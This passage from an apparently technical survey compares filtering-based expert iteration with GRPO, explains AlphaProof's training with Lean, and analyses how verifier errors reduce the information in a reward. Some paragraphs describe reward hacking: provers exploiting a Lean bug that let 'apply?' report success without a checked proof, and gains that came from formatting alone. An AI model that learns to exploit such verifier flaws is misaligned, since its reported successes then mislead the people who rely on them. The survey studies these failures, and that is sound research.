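| Policy gradient, rewards of 1 and −1, no baseline | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

The correction in the third method reweights tokens whose probability has changed since the model generated them, and limits how large the change can be. Filtering with this correction nearly matched GRPO.

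Filtering also learned faster at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. By then the entropy of the filtered model's choices had fallen sharply, so its attempts had become very similar. GRPO kept more variety, which Xiong and colleagues attribute to the failed attempts. They also found that failed attempts can do harm, because the plain policy gradient improved most when they removed problems on which every attempt had failed. On those problems it pushed the model away from all four attempts without a successful one to push it towards.

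Chaudhry found a much larger gap in October 2026. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and report one result, such as a count or a sum. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with LoRA adapters in two ways, using the same problems and verifier. Filtering used a single set of attempts that the model wrote before training, while GRPO sampled new attempts at each of its 300 steps. The first two rows of this table compare runs with equal numbers of attempts.

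| Training problems | Filtering | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| Mixed, only those the model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 |

The untrained model scored 67.3%, so filtering barely helped, even though Chaudhry tried nine settings for filtering on each set of problems and only one for GRPO. In the easy and mixed comparisons, each method received 19,200 verdicts, so each had the same ceiling on information. The methods differed in which attempts received verdicts and how training used those verdicts.

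Part of the gap came from old samples. When Chaudhry resampled over three rounds, filtering's score on the third set rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, recovering about 30% of GRPO's lead. That 3.2-point gain is close to the 2.3 points by which the same model's score could vary between machines. The rest of the lead could come from GRPO's use of failed attempts, its more frequent resampling, its higher learning rate or its extra attempts on that set, but the experiment does not separate these causes. The shortage of solutions to hard problems may also matter, because most of GRPO's gain was on those problems. Chaudhry suggests limiting the number of solutions kept per problem but did not test this.

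The two experiments show that filtering a fixed set of old attempts can do much worse than GRPO. They don't show that selecting passes is a poor way to learn, since Xiong and colleagues came within a point of GRPO by selecting passes from fresh attempts.

### Wrong reasoning that passes

Because an answer checker ignores the reasoning, fine-tuning can train the model on the faulty argument behind a lucky guess. This happens more often when answers are easier to guess. Suppose a model reasons correctly in 10% of its attempts and guesses at random in the rest. On yes/no questions, half of the guesses pass, so 82% of the kept solutions contain bad reasoning. If the answer is an integer from 0 to 999, the figure is below 1%. Real errors are less random, and a common mistake can lead to the right answer far more often than a blind guess would.

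*STaR* reports this problem for tasks with few possible answers and leaves open how to filter out the bad reasoning. Its extra step, which shows the model the answer, weakens the check further. The model can then write almost any argument and end with the right number, so a pass is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Lean avoids this particular problem because it checks the whole proof.

Selection also can't separate the useful parts of a solution from the author's habits. Suppose all eight programs in the exercise open with the same needless comment. Fine-tuning on the two that pass makes both the comment and the working loop more likely. In GRPO, the eight advantages add up to zero, so their effects on the comment cancel if the update doesn't adjust for length. Failed attempts therefore help show which features are unrelated to passing.

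Some habits do affect the verdict without improving the reasoning. In Chaudhry's runs, filtering raised the accuracy of randomly sampled answers from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%, but accuracy hardly changed when the model always chose its most probable token. The trained models gave their final answer in the requested format more often and hit the length limit less often. A separate run that rewarded only the format, whether or not the answer was correct, raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%. Better formatting could therefore account for all of the gain from filtering.

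### Why the loop narrows

Perfect filtering does not favour one correct solution over another. Suppose a model uses approach A in 9% of its attempts and approach B in 1%. If both always pass and all other attempts fail, A and B make up 90% and 10% of the attempts that are kept, so the ratio between them is still nine to one.

A gradient step does change the ratio. A simple policy might have one adjustable score for each approach, with a higher score meaning a higher probability. The first step raises A's score nine times as much as B's, because A supplies nine times as many passes. Training to completion on enough filtered text would restore the original ratio, but a method that takes one step on each fresh batch of samples widens the gap each time. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves that in an idealised model of GRPO, the correct approach with the highest starting probability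 eventually takes over completely.

The reward does not favour variety among correct programs. Dymetman points out that a policy that always writes the same correct program gets the same perfect average reward as one that writes a thousand different correct programs. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which in theory favours the second policy. In practice, a network may be unable to represent the ideal mixture of programs, and a strong emphasis on passing can then push it towards a few solutions it can produce reliably.

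Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, so nine of the 27 pass. The original model passes 35% of the time. The model in training chooses each symbol using only the previous one, so it has no record of the first symbol when it chooses the third. It can still pass reliably by repeating one symbol. With a moderately strong emphasis on passing, 97% of its output was 000, 111 or 222. With a stronger emphasis, 97% was 000 alone. Perfect filtering would produce the six passing sequences with a different middle symbol about half the time.

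When Dymetman fitted the same restricted model directly to the filtered distribution, as fine-tuning on filtered text does, it covered the passing sequences far better but passed only 39% of the time. Language models are much more flexible than this toy model, but Dymetman expects a similar trade-off in them, because a network can memorise one solution more easily than it can reproduce all the solutions in the right proportions. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

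Small samples further narrow the range of approaches the model uses, as they do in GRPO, because they can miss a rare correct approach. The next round then samples from a model trained only on the other approaches. Careful selection can slow this narrowing. Polu and colleagues removed duplicates across all rounds and found this important for keeping the process stable. *EvolveSearch* keeps only the attempt that used its tools most for each question, so that easy questions do not fill the training set with near-identical attempts.

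Training against failed attempts can also preserve variety, because making a wrong response less likely frees probability for approaches that no attempt used. Chaudhry cites experiments in which Xinyu Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained separately on passes and on fails. Training only on passes made a single attempt more likely to succeed but lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. Training only against fails often matched GRPO.

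## How AlphaProof learns from Lean's verdicts

AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, learns by expert iteration in Lean, with a tree search as the expert. Lean checks the finished proof and also returns feedback to the prover on every step.

### What Lean returns

Most Lean proofs are sequences of tactics, or proof steps. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lean runs a proof one tactic at a time and tracks the goals still to prove. After each tactic, Lean returns either an error or the remaining goals. Once no goals remain, the kernel checks the whole proof.

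For example, suppose a prover has to show that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n*. Lean's definition of addition makes *n* + 0 = *n* true immediately, but 0 + *n* = *n* needs an argument.

| Tactic | What Lean returns |
|---|---|
| Use induction on *n* | Two goals: 0 + 0 = 0, and 0 + (*k* + 1) = *k* + 1 given that 0 + *k* = *k* |
| Compute both sides of the first goal | One goal left |
| Replace 0 + *k* with *k* | Error: 0 + *k* does not appear in the goal |
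| Regroup 0 + (*k* + 1) as (0 + *k*) + 1 | One goal: (0 + *k*) + 1 = *k* + 1 |
| Replace 0 + *k* with *k* | No goals left |

A prover that wrote the whole proof at once and forgot to regroup would get the same failing verdict as a page of nonsense. When Lean reports after each tactic, the prover can keep the first two tactics and try something else at the third.

Lean can save the prover many attempts by rejecting wrong tactics immediately. Suppose a proof needs 20 tactics and the prover picks a correct one half the time. Only about one complete attempt in a million (2<sup>20</sup>) would succeed. With immediate rejection, the prover would have to try only about 40 tactics in total.

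Real proofs fall between these two figures, because Lean rejects only illegal steps, and a legal step can still be useless. To prove *n* ≤ *n* + 5, a prover may legally try to show that *n* ≤ *n* + 6 and *n* + 6 ≤ *n* + 5. Lean returns these two goals without an error, although the second is false. The number of remaining goals doesn't measure progress either, since the useful induction step above raised it from one to two. The prover therefore needs its own estimate of which goals are worth pursuing.

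### Human proofs and translated problems

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system modelled on the board-game program AlphaZero. Its 3-billion-parameter network reads the current goals, proposes tactics, and estimates how promising the position is.

Hubert and colleagues report the size of each training stage in their supplementary tables. Pre-training used 300 billion tokens and 3 million steps of 4,096 sequences each, or roughly 50 passes through the data if the sequences were full length. The developers then fine-tuned the network on 300,000 state–tactic pairs from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Each pair consists of the goals at one point in a human-written proof and the tactic the human used there. The proof of 0 + *n* = *n* would supply four pairs, leaving out the failed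 tactic. Fine-tuning took only 500 steps, or about seven passes through the pairs, but it enabled the network to finish some proofs, which was necessary because reinforcement learning could not have started from a pass rate of practically zero.

Few people write mathematics in Lean, so problems stated in Lean were scarce. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, according to its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). The company started with about one million problems. Nature Asia (2025) reports 80 million translated statements. If both figures describe the same collection, each problem produced about 80 Lean statements on average.

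The translator supplied statements without proofs, and nobody knew which of them were true. Lean, unlike an answer checker, needs no stored solution, so AlphaProof could train on these problems without anyone solving them first.

### How one proof becomes many examples

AlphaProof looks for a proof by building a tree. The statement is at the root, each branch is a tactic, and each new position is what Lean returns after that tactic. In each simulation, the search follows promising branches to an unexplored position, where the network proposes tactics and estimates the position's value. The search passes that estimate back up the tree so the next simulation can choose better. The search initially samples six tactics at a position and adds more at positions it visits often.

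In a board game, one good move is enough, but a proof by induction needs both of its goals proved. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaProof's developers, describes a special node for such sets of goals that passes back the result of the hardest one. If one goal looks easy and the other nearly hopeless, the tactic that created them gets a poor estimate. An average would make the tactic look passable and lead the search into a branch that it probably can't finish.

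When a search succeeds, training can use every step on the path. A proof with 20 tactics gives 20 state–tactic pairs, each of which trains the network to propose that tactic for those goals. The states along the path also train the value estimate, but errors in that estimate count only a thousandth as much as errors in the choice of tactics.

The main training run kept a store of 60 million pairs from the system's own proofs, 200 times the number of human pairs. It ran for a million steps of 4,096 examples each, and one example in ten came from the human set, so each human pair came up about 1,400 times. The developers evidently wanted the network to keep training on human pairs long after pairs from its own proofs outnumbered them.

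As in other forms of expert iteration, the verdict on a finished proof carries at most one bit, and the network writes the tactics. Lean calculates the goals paired with those tactics. The goals add no information in Shannon's sense, since they follow from the statement, the tactics and Lean's rules. But they help a learner with limited computation a great deal, because a network that had to keep track of the goals by itself would sometimes get them wrong.

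A correct proof can still contain useless steps, and training reinforces those too. One of the published AlphaProof proofs, for a 2016 problem from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, evaluates an integral. The proof includes a split into two cases, one in which there are no real numbers and one in which there are some. Lean accepts this because the impossible case is easy to rule out and the kernel checks only whether each step is valid, not whether it helps.

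### Which statements to try, and how hard

AlphaProof trains on 80 million statements whose truth and difficulty are unknown, so most attempts could easily be wasted. It therefore assigns each statement a weight that determines how often training returns to it.

| Label | Weight |
|---|---|
| Interesting | 1 |
| Undecided | 0.1 |
| Fully proved | 0.001 |
| Disproved | 0 |

The labels suggest that "interesting" statements are mainly those the system proves only some of the time. Verdicts on these carry the most information. If the system proves a statement in 99% of attempts, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits, so cutting the statement's weight a thousandfold loses little information. Verdicts on disproved statements carry even less, because no attempt to prove one can succeed and another attempt to disprove it would probably succeed again.

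Half of all attempts try to disprove the statement by proving its negation. This protects the run against bad translations. Suppose the network can prove 20% of true statements and disprove 20% of false ones. If 90% of the statements were false and the network only tried to prove them, 2% of attempts would pass and a verdict would carry at most 0.14 bits. If it instead tried to prove or disprove each statement with equal probability, 10% of attempts would pass whatever share of the statements was false, and a verdict would carry at most 0.47 bits. But if all the statements were true, splitting the attempts this way would halve the pass rate from 20% and lower the maximum from 0.72 bits to 0.47.

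Each failed search for a proof also increases the budget for the next search on the same statement. A new statement gets 250 simulations, and each failure multiplies that number by 1.17. The budget reaches its cap of 16,000 after 27 failures. Those 27 searches use about 100,000 simulations in total, less than a quarter of what they would use if every search ran at the cap.

A small budget is enough for easy statements and leaves more computation for others, while a larger budget raises the pass rate on hard ones. *Knapsack RL* instead gives hard problems more attempts of the same size, which doesn't change the chance that any single attempt succeeds. But a search at the cap uses 64 times as much computation as the first one, so it has to be far more informative to justify the difference. Raising the pass rate from 0.1% to 50% would be enough, because a verdict would then carry about 88 times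 as much information, but raising it from 10% to 50% would only about double the information.

### Training on variants of one problem

AlphaProof can't solve some problems even with its largest search. For these, it uses test-time reinforcement learning, which generates up to millions of variants of each problem and runs the training loop on them. If the problem concerns all whole numbers, for example, a variant might cover only the even ones or require a weaker bound.

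Training on easier variants of a problem can raise the pass rate on the original above zero, as easier graph puzzles did for Prakash and Buvanesh. AlphaProof's search budget also grows faster during this training. It starts at 125 simulations and doubles after each failure, reaching 16,000 after seven failures.

The table shows the percentage of past problems that AlphaProof solved from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and from the Putnam competition. The first two rows give results for tree search alone, and the last two give results with added training on variants. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips.

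| Computation per problem | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics | Putnam analysis | Putnam linear algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8 | 38.6 | 11.2 | 40.1 | 16.5 |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1 | 61.3 | 13.5 | 43.0 | 16.7 |
| 50 TPU-days | 67.9 | 70.3 | 17.6 | 51.8 | 27.8 |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6 | 75.7 | 20.3 | 64.3 | 38.9 |

The rows with training on variants use at least 100 times as much computation as the longest plain search, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from the training itself. In linear algebra, 360 times more search added 0.2 percentage points and the switch to variants then added 11, which suggests that searching longer with the same network had stopped helping. But the percentages fit a set of only 18 problems, so 11 points is two problems. On Putnam geometry, the score fell from 39.5% with 12 TPU-hours of search to 30.0%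 with 50 TPU-days of training on variants.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Students had nine hours in all, while the systems took up to three days on some problems.

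People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. Lean can check a proof that (1, 1) is the only solution, but someone has to propose (1, 1) first. For problems that asked for an answer, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidates, which always included the right one, according to the published article quoted in Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread opened by one of AlphaProof's developers. Each wrong candidate produced a false statement, so AlphaProof's practice at disproving helped here too.

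### When the statement is wrong

A proof that the kernel accepts establishes the Lean statement, but small details of the translation can make that statement differ from the original problem. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The formula (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n* holds for all integers, but if a translator declares *n* a natural number, it is false in Lean at *n* = 0. Division by zero and the square root of −1 also return zero.

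Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to score provers. They ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems across all 13 released versions and got 4,833 warnings. Lean could certify the fault for 398 of these, for instance with a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

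These totals are not error rates, because many warnings are false alarms, the versions overlap, and one problem can trigger several warnings. Exactly half of the 398 certified faults come from one mistake in the ProverBench collection, which declared statements as axioms, so that a prover could "prove" such a statement by citing it.

Other faults were more varied. One problem in the ProofNet collection left out the original's condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, so the Lean version claims more than the original. An early version of a CombiBench problem had contradictory assumptions, so anything followed from them. The source for one ProverBench problem had two variables swapped in its formula, so the error was there before translation.

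Such faults can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with certified faults, all impossible to prove, and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Statements weaker than the original problem raise scores instead, and provers scored lower on a version of ProofNet in which the team had repaired those statements.

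The software around the kernel can also fail. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean allowed the "apply?" tactic to report success without a kernel-checked theorem. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published solutions depended on this bug. A training run that used these reports of success as its reward would reinforce exploiting the bug.

Finding mistranslations is harder than finding bugs because it requires comparing the Lean statement with what a person meant. Language models can help. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known errors in a test set, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right, so people still had to sort them. The prompt for an automatic audit in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) suggests testing special cases of the definitions and theorems. Tsoukalas and colleagues took a similar precaution with conjectures about integer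 sequences by requiring their system to prove that the Lean definition gave the right first few terms before it could attempt a conjecture.

A mistranslation matters much less for training. The aim is to learn how to find proofs, and a valid proof of the wrong statement is still valid. The statement (*n* − 1) + 1 = *n* is useless as a translation, but it is a reasonable exercise in finding a counterexample, and every state–tactic pair from the resulting disproof is correct. AlphaProof's weights also limit the damage from statements that are trivial by accident. The network soon proves them every time, and training then rarely returns to them. Contradictory assumptions would be more harmful if they were common and hard to spot, because the network would learn to look for contradictions instead of proving things.

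The same mistake is serious when the proof has to answer the original question. Gupta and Joshi report on a training method that translates a model's answers into Lean and tries to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so nearly one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong, even though Lean's kernel had checked their proofs.

Strong provers are good at exposing these errors. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a prover on a public collection of research conjectures in Lean, and it found a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture. Mathematicians have known since the early 2000s that the conjecture is true, but the Lean version was missing an assumption.

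### Provers that write whole proofs

Many later provers, including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, write a complete proof as text and then submit it. This simplifies training because the prover is an ordinary language model, and the developer can use the same loop as for mathematics answers or code, with one verdict for each proof. The model can also plan ahead by stating an intermediate result and proving it before it is needed. But it gets no feedback after each tactic, so one bad step at the end makes the whole attempt fail.

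Developers of such provers usually report pass@N, the share of problems solved within N attempts per problem. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) also tests its model on altered versions of 244 familiar problems, which helps separate skill from memory. Its checks ensure that each altered statement is well formed, but the statement can still be false.

A model can recover much of the lost feedback if it can run Lean while it works. It writes a draft, reads the errors and open goals, and edits the draft. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 was trained to call such tools and solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition. Two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12.

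### Lean in training and Lean at run time

In AlphaProof's training, Lean's verdicts change the network's weights, so a proof of one statement can help with every later one. At run time, Lean's errors and goals usually go only into the model's working text for the current problem, without changing the weights. Test-time reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it does so while the system works on a single problem.

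At run time, Lean's verdicts also serve as a filter. A system that succeeds in 1% of its attempts would be of little use if a person had to read them all, but Lean can discard the other 99%. A pass then matters mainly as a guarantee that the proof is correct, and less as a training signal.

By 2026, general language models that used Lean at run time had overtaken AlphaProof. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe AlphaProof Nexus, whose main agent used Gemini to write and revise proofs and could send individual goals to AlphaProof, which returned a proof, a disproof or a failure. In May 2026, they reported that this agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars each, and had proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. They then tried simpler versions on the nine solved Erdős problems. Gemini with only Lean's feedback also solved all nine, although it cost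 more on the hardest, while AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none.

The full agent also had to work around the pass/fail verdict, because it kept a population of unfinished proofs and improved the best ones, and Lean gives every unfinished proof the same verdict. The team therefore had a second language model compare drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and ranked them with Elo ratings, as in chess. Counting proved goals would have worked poorly because, in failed drafts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved intermediate result that restated the original problem. Such a draft could have nine of its ten goals proved and be no closer to a solution.

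In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general models a simple set of tools and the same 492 conjectures. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%) at about $10 per success. AlphaProof Nexus had settled 9% at a similar cost. Adamczewski checked the proofs in a sealed environment to prevent cheating, but did not check whether the statements were faithful translations, and expects that some are not. Tsoukalas and colleagues had reviewed all 44 of their successes by hand, so part of the gap could come from mistranslated conjectures that were easy to settle.

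Moalla and colleagues reported even stronger results in October 2026. Their program, h1, lets a general model edit a Lean file, shows the model the errors and open goals after every edit, and has it summarise its progress whenever a submitted proof fails. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, all the solvable ones by the paper's count. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO. It solved 78 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, compared with 50 for AlphaProof. An open model in the same program matched AlphaProof's 50 at an estimated cost of less than $0.30 per problem. The program also settled eight of 236 conjectures listed as open.

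These results don't make AlphaProof's training method obsolete. The general models also had to learn mathematics, and their developers may well have used Lean in training, though the experiments can't show whether they did. The experiments do show that a capable model can benefit greatly from Lean's feedback without any change to its weights. Moalla and colleagues found that, for a given model, the number of problems solved and the cost depended heavily on how efficiently the program connected the model to Lean.

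Some large projects use Lean to confirm long arguments. Gauss, a system from Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the proofs of the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) cites OpenAI's Lean version of its September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.

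## How verifier errors reduce the information

Answer checkers and test suites make mistakes more often than Lean's kernel, which almost never accepts an invalid proof. A false positive is a wrong response that passes, and a false negative is a correct response that fails. Both reduce the information a verdict carries about correctness, and some of these errors also push training in the wrong direction.

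### The verdict as a noisy channel

In information theory, an unreliable verifier is a noisy channel whose input is whether the response is correct and whose output is the verdict. Two rates describe the channel. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct responses that pass, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that pass.

So far *p* has stood for the pass rate, which equals the model's accuracy if the verifier makes no mistakes. Here the two differ, so *p* now stands for the probability that a response is correct, and the pass rate is

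$$q = p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

The verdict's information about correctness is its entropy minus the part of that entropy that comes from the verifier's own errors:

$$I = H(q) - p\,H(\text{TPR}) - (1-p)\,H(\text{FPR})$$

If the verifier makes no errors, the last two terms are zero and the formula reduces to *H*(*p*). The formula measures only information about whether the response is right, whereas the earlier limits applied to information about whatever standard the verifier used.

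Suppose a model is right 20% of the time, and the verifier passes every correct response and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 responses, 20 correct ones and 8 wrong ones pass. The errors raise the verdict's entropy from 0.72 to 0.86 bits, but 0.38 bits of that is noise. This leaves 0.48 bits of information about whether the response is correct, a third less than an error-free verifier would give.

On hard problems, even a small false positive rate can remove much of the information. If the model is right 1% of the time, a 5% false positive rate reduces the information per verdict from 0.081 to 0.042 bits. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 correct ones and 495 wrong ones pass, so about five in six accepted responses are wrong. Expert iteration on the accepted responses would train the model mostly on wrong solutions.

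False negatives remove much less information than false positives on problems the model rarely solves, because there are few correct responses to reject. If the verifier failed 5% of correct responses and passed no wrong ones, the verdict would still carry 0.075 bits. False negatives remove more information than false positives when the model nearly always solves the problem.

### What answer checkers get wrong

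In mathematics, rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99% of the answers these checkers passed were correct, but on average they passed only 86–93% of the correct answers, and only 35–58% on general science questions. In another, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The checkers had usually rejected them because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

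How often a checker rejects correct answers depends heavily on how the developer configures it. An audit tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the stored ones. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. The audit also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or larger.

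A language model used as a verifier tends instead to accept wrong answers. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, compared a rule-based checker with a language model on the MATH-500 problems. According to the survey, the rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while the language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. If the false negatives are a share of correct responses and the false positives a share of wrong ones, then when half the responses are correct, a verdict from the rule-based checker carries 0.75 bits and one from the language model carries 0.20.

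### Information without direction

A verifier that failed every correct response and passed every wrong one would carry *H*(*p*) bits, as much as a perfect verifier, because anyone who knew about the fault could reverse the verdicts. But a policy gradient uses the verdicts as given, so it would make wrong responses more likely.

To see what errors do to the direction of training, take the average advantage of each kind of response, using the pass rate *q* as the baseline:

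$$\text{correct: } \text{TPR} - q = (1-p)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

$$\text{wrong: } \text{FPR} - q = -p\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

With a perfect verifier these would be 1 − *p* and −*p*. Errors multiply both by the same factor, known as Youden's index:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

*J* is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that ignores the response, and −1 for one that is always wrong. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that random errors multiply the expected gradient by *J* when the advantage is the reward minus its mean.

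GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change. Its gradient is therefore scaled by

$$J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

This factor is 0.80 in the example with 20% accuracy, where *J* is 0.9, but only 0.40 in the example with 1% accuracy, where *J* is 0.95. GRPO normally gives rare successes a strong push, but in the second example false positives make passes six times as common, which weakens that push.

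Rad and colleagues turned *J* into a prediction about whole training runs. They write their equation for the probability of a wrong response. For the probability *p* of a correct one, its simplest form is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where *t* is training time and η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome. If *J* is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%. If it is zero, accuracy only drifts at random. If it is negative, accuracy falls towards zero. Errors that leave *J* positive should change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. At *J* = 0.5, training should need roughly twice as many steps.

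One experiment tested the effect of verifier errors by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test suite's verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
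| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The sign of *J* predicted the direction every time. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. The collapse at *J* = −0.1 is surprisingly complete for such a weak push in the wrong direction. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer responses, some of which hit the length limit and fail automatically, so the true *J* may have been lower than intended.

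The two rows with *J* = 0.3 differ because the speed of learning does not depend on *J* alone. At an accuracy of 12.8%, the equation predicts learning about 2.3 times as fast when all the errors are false negatives as when they are all false positives. The noisy-channel formula gives a similar ratio, with 0.12 bits per verdict for false negatives and 0.06 for false positives. Rad and colleagues instead cite their results for late training, but those favour the setting with only false positives, because false negatives slow the final approach to perfect accuracy.

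The claim that errors affect only how fast the model learns also requires training without a penalty for moving away from the original model. With such a penalty, training settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward signal leads to lower final accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove this for GRPO.

### How much random error training tolerates

Some training runs tolerate a lot of random verifier error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on short Python exercises, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In a randomly chosen fraction of groups, they reversed every test result for all 16 attempts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the error-free runs. With 30% reversed, it was about two points below them. The true losses could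 be larger, because there were only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting. At 40%, where *J* is 0.2, the best score fell from 90.0% to 81.7%.

At 50%, *J* is zero, yet the score rose from 48.7% before training to a best of 59.9%. The developers had left the reward's penalty for responses without a code block unchanged, so the model could still learn the format.

Reversing results separately for each attempt did more harm than reversing them for whole groups at the same *J*. With 10% of results reversed, Qwen3-8B's best score was 86.4% with separate reversals and 89.1% with group reversals. GLM4-9B showed a similar gap, though some of these settings had only one or two runs.

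At the same error rate, reversing a whole group of verdicts together removes less information than reversing verdicts independently. Suppose a group has 16 pass/fail verdicts and the model is right half the time. If there is a 10% chance that the whole group is reversed, the verdicts still carry 15.5 of their 16 bits, because the only unknown is whether the reversal happened. If each verdict has its own 10% chance of reversal, they carry 8.5 bits. The two kinds of error also affect GRPO differently. If all 16 attempts are correct, reversing the whole group leaves every reward equal, so every advantage stays at zero. With independent reversals, 81% of such groups would contain a false difference in reward. If only one of the 16 correct attempts were rejected, it would get an advantage of −3.87.

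Real answer checkers seem to fall in between. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between rejections of correct answers across eight attempts at the same problem, although shared difficulty could explain part of it.

El Mansouri and colleagues trained models with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and flipped verdicts separately for each response. The loss in accuracy varied greatly between models. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

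| Model and test | *J* = 1 | *J* = 0.7 | *J* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 |

At *J* = 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing. Part of the damage came from the training set-up, which had a fixed length, penalized moving away from the original model, and left out GRPO's usual limit on how much one update can change a response's probability. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring this limit raised a noisy run's score by about 6 points.

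The prediction fails most clearly in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which reversed the rewards for a random share of questions. According to the survey, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% when none were reversed. At 50% it learned nothing, as *J* = 0 predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* is 0.4 and learning should only have slowed down.

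*J* describes the average effect on the policy but not the variation around it, which can outweigh a weak average effect in a run of limited length. A low starting accuracy would make that more likely, since most of the rewarded responses would then be wrong. Low starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8%. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links a model's tolerance of faulty rewards to how well it already handles the type of task. In its experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing from faulty rewards in mathematics, but both it and Qwen2.5-7B improved on some logic tasks even when the rewards were random.

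Qwen's apparent robustness to noisy rewards in mathematics also calls for caution. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5's gains from noisy or random rewards have not carried over to Llama or OLMo, and suggests that Qwen's training data included the test problems.

### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

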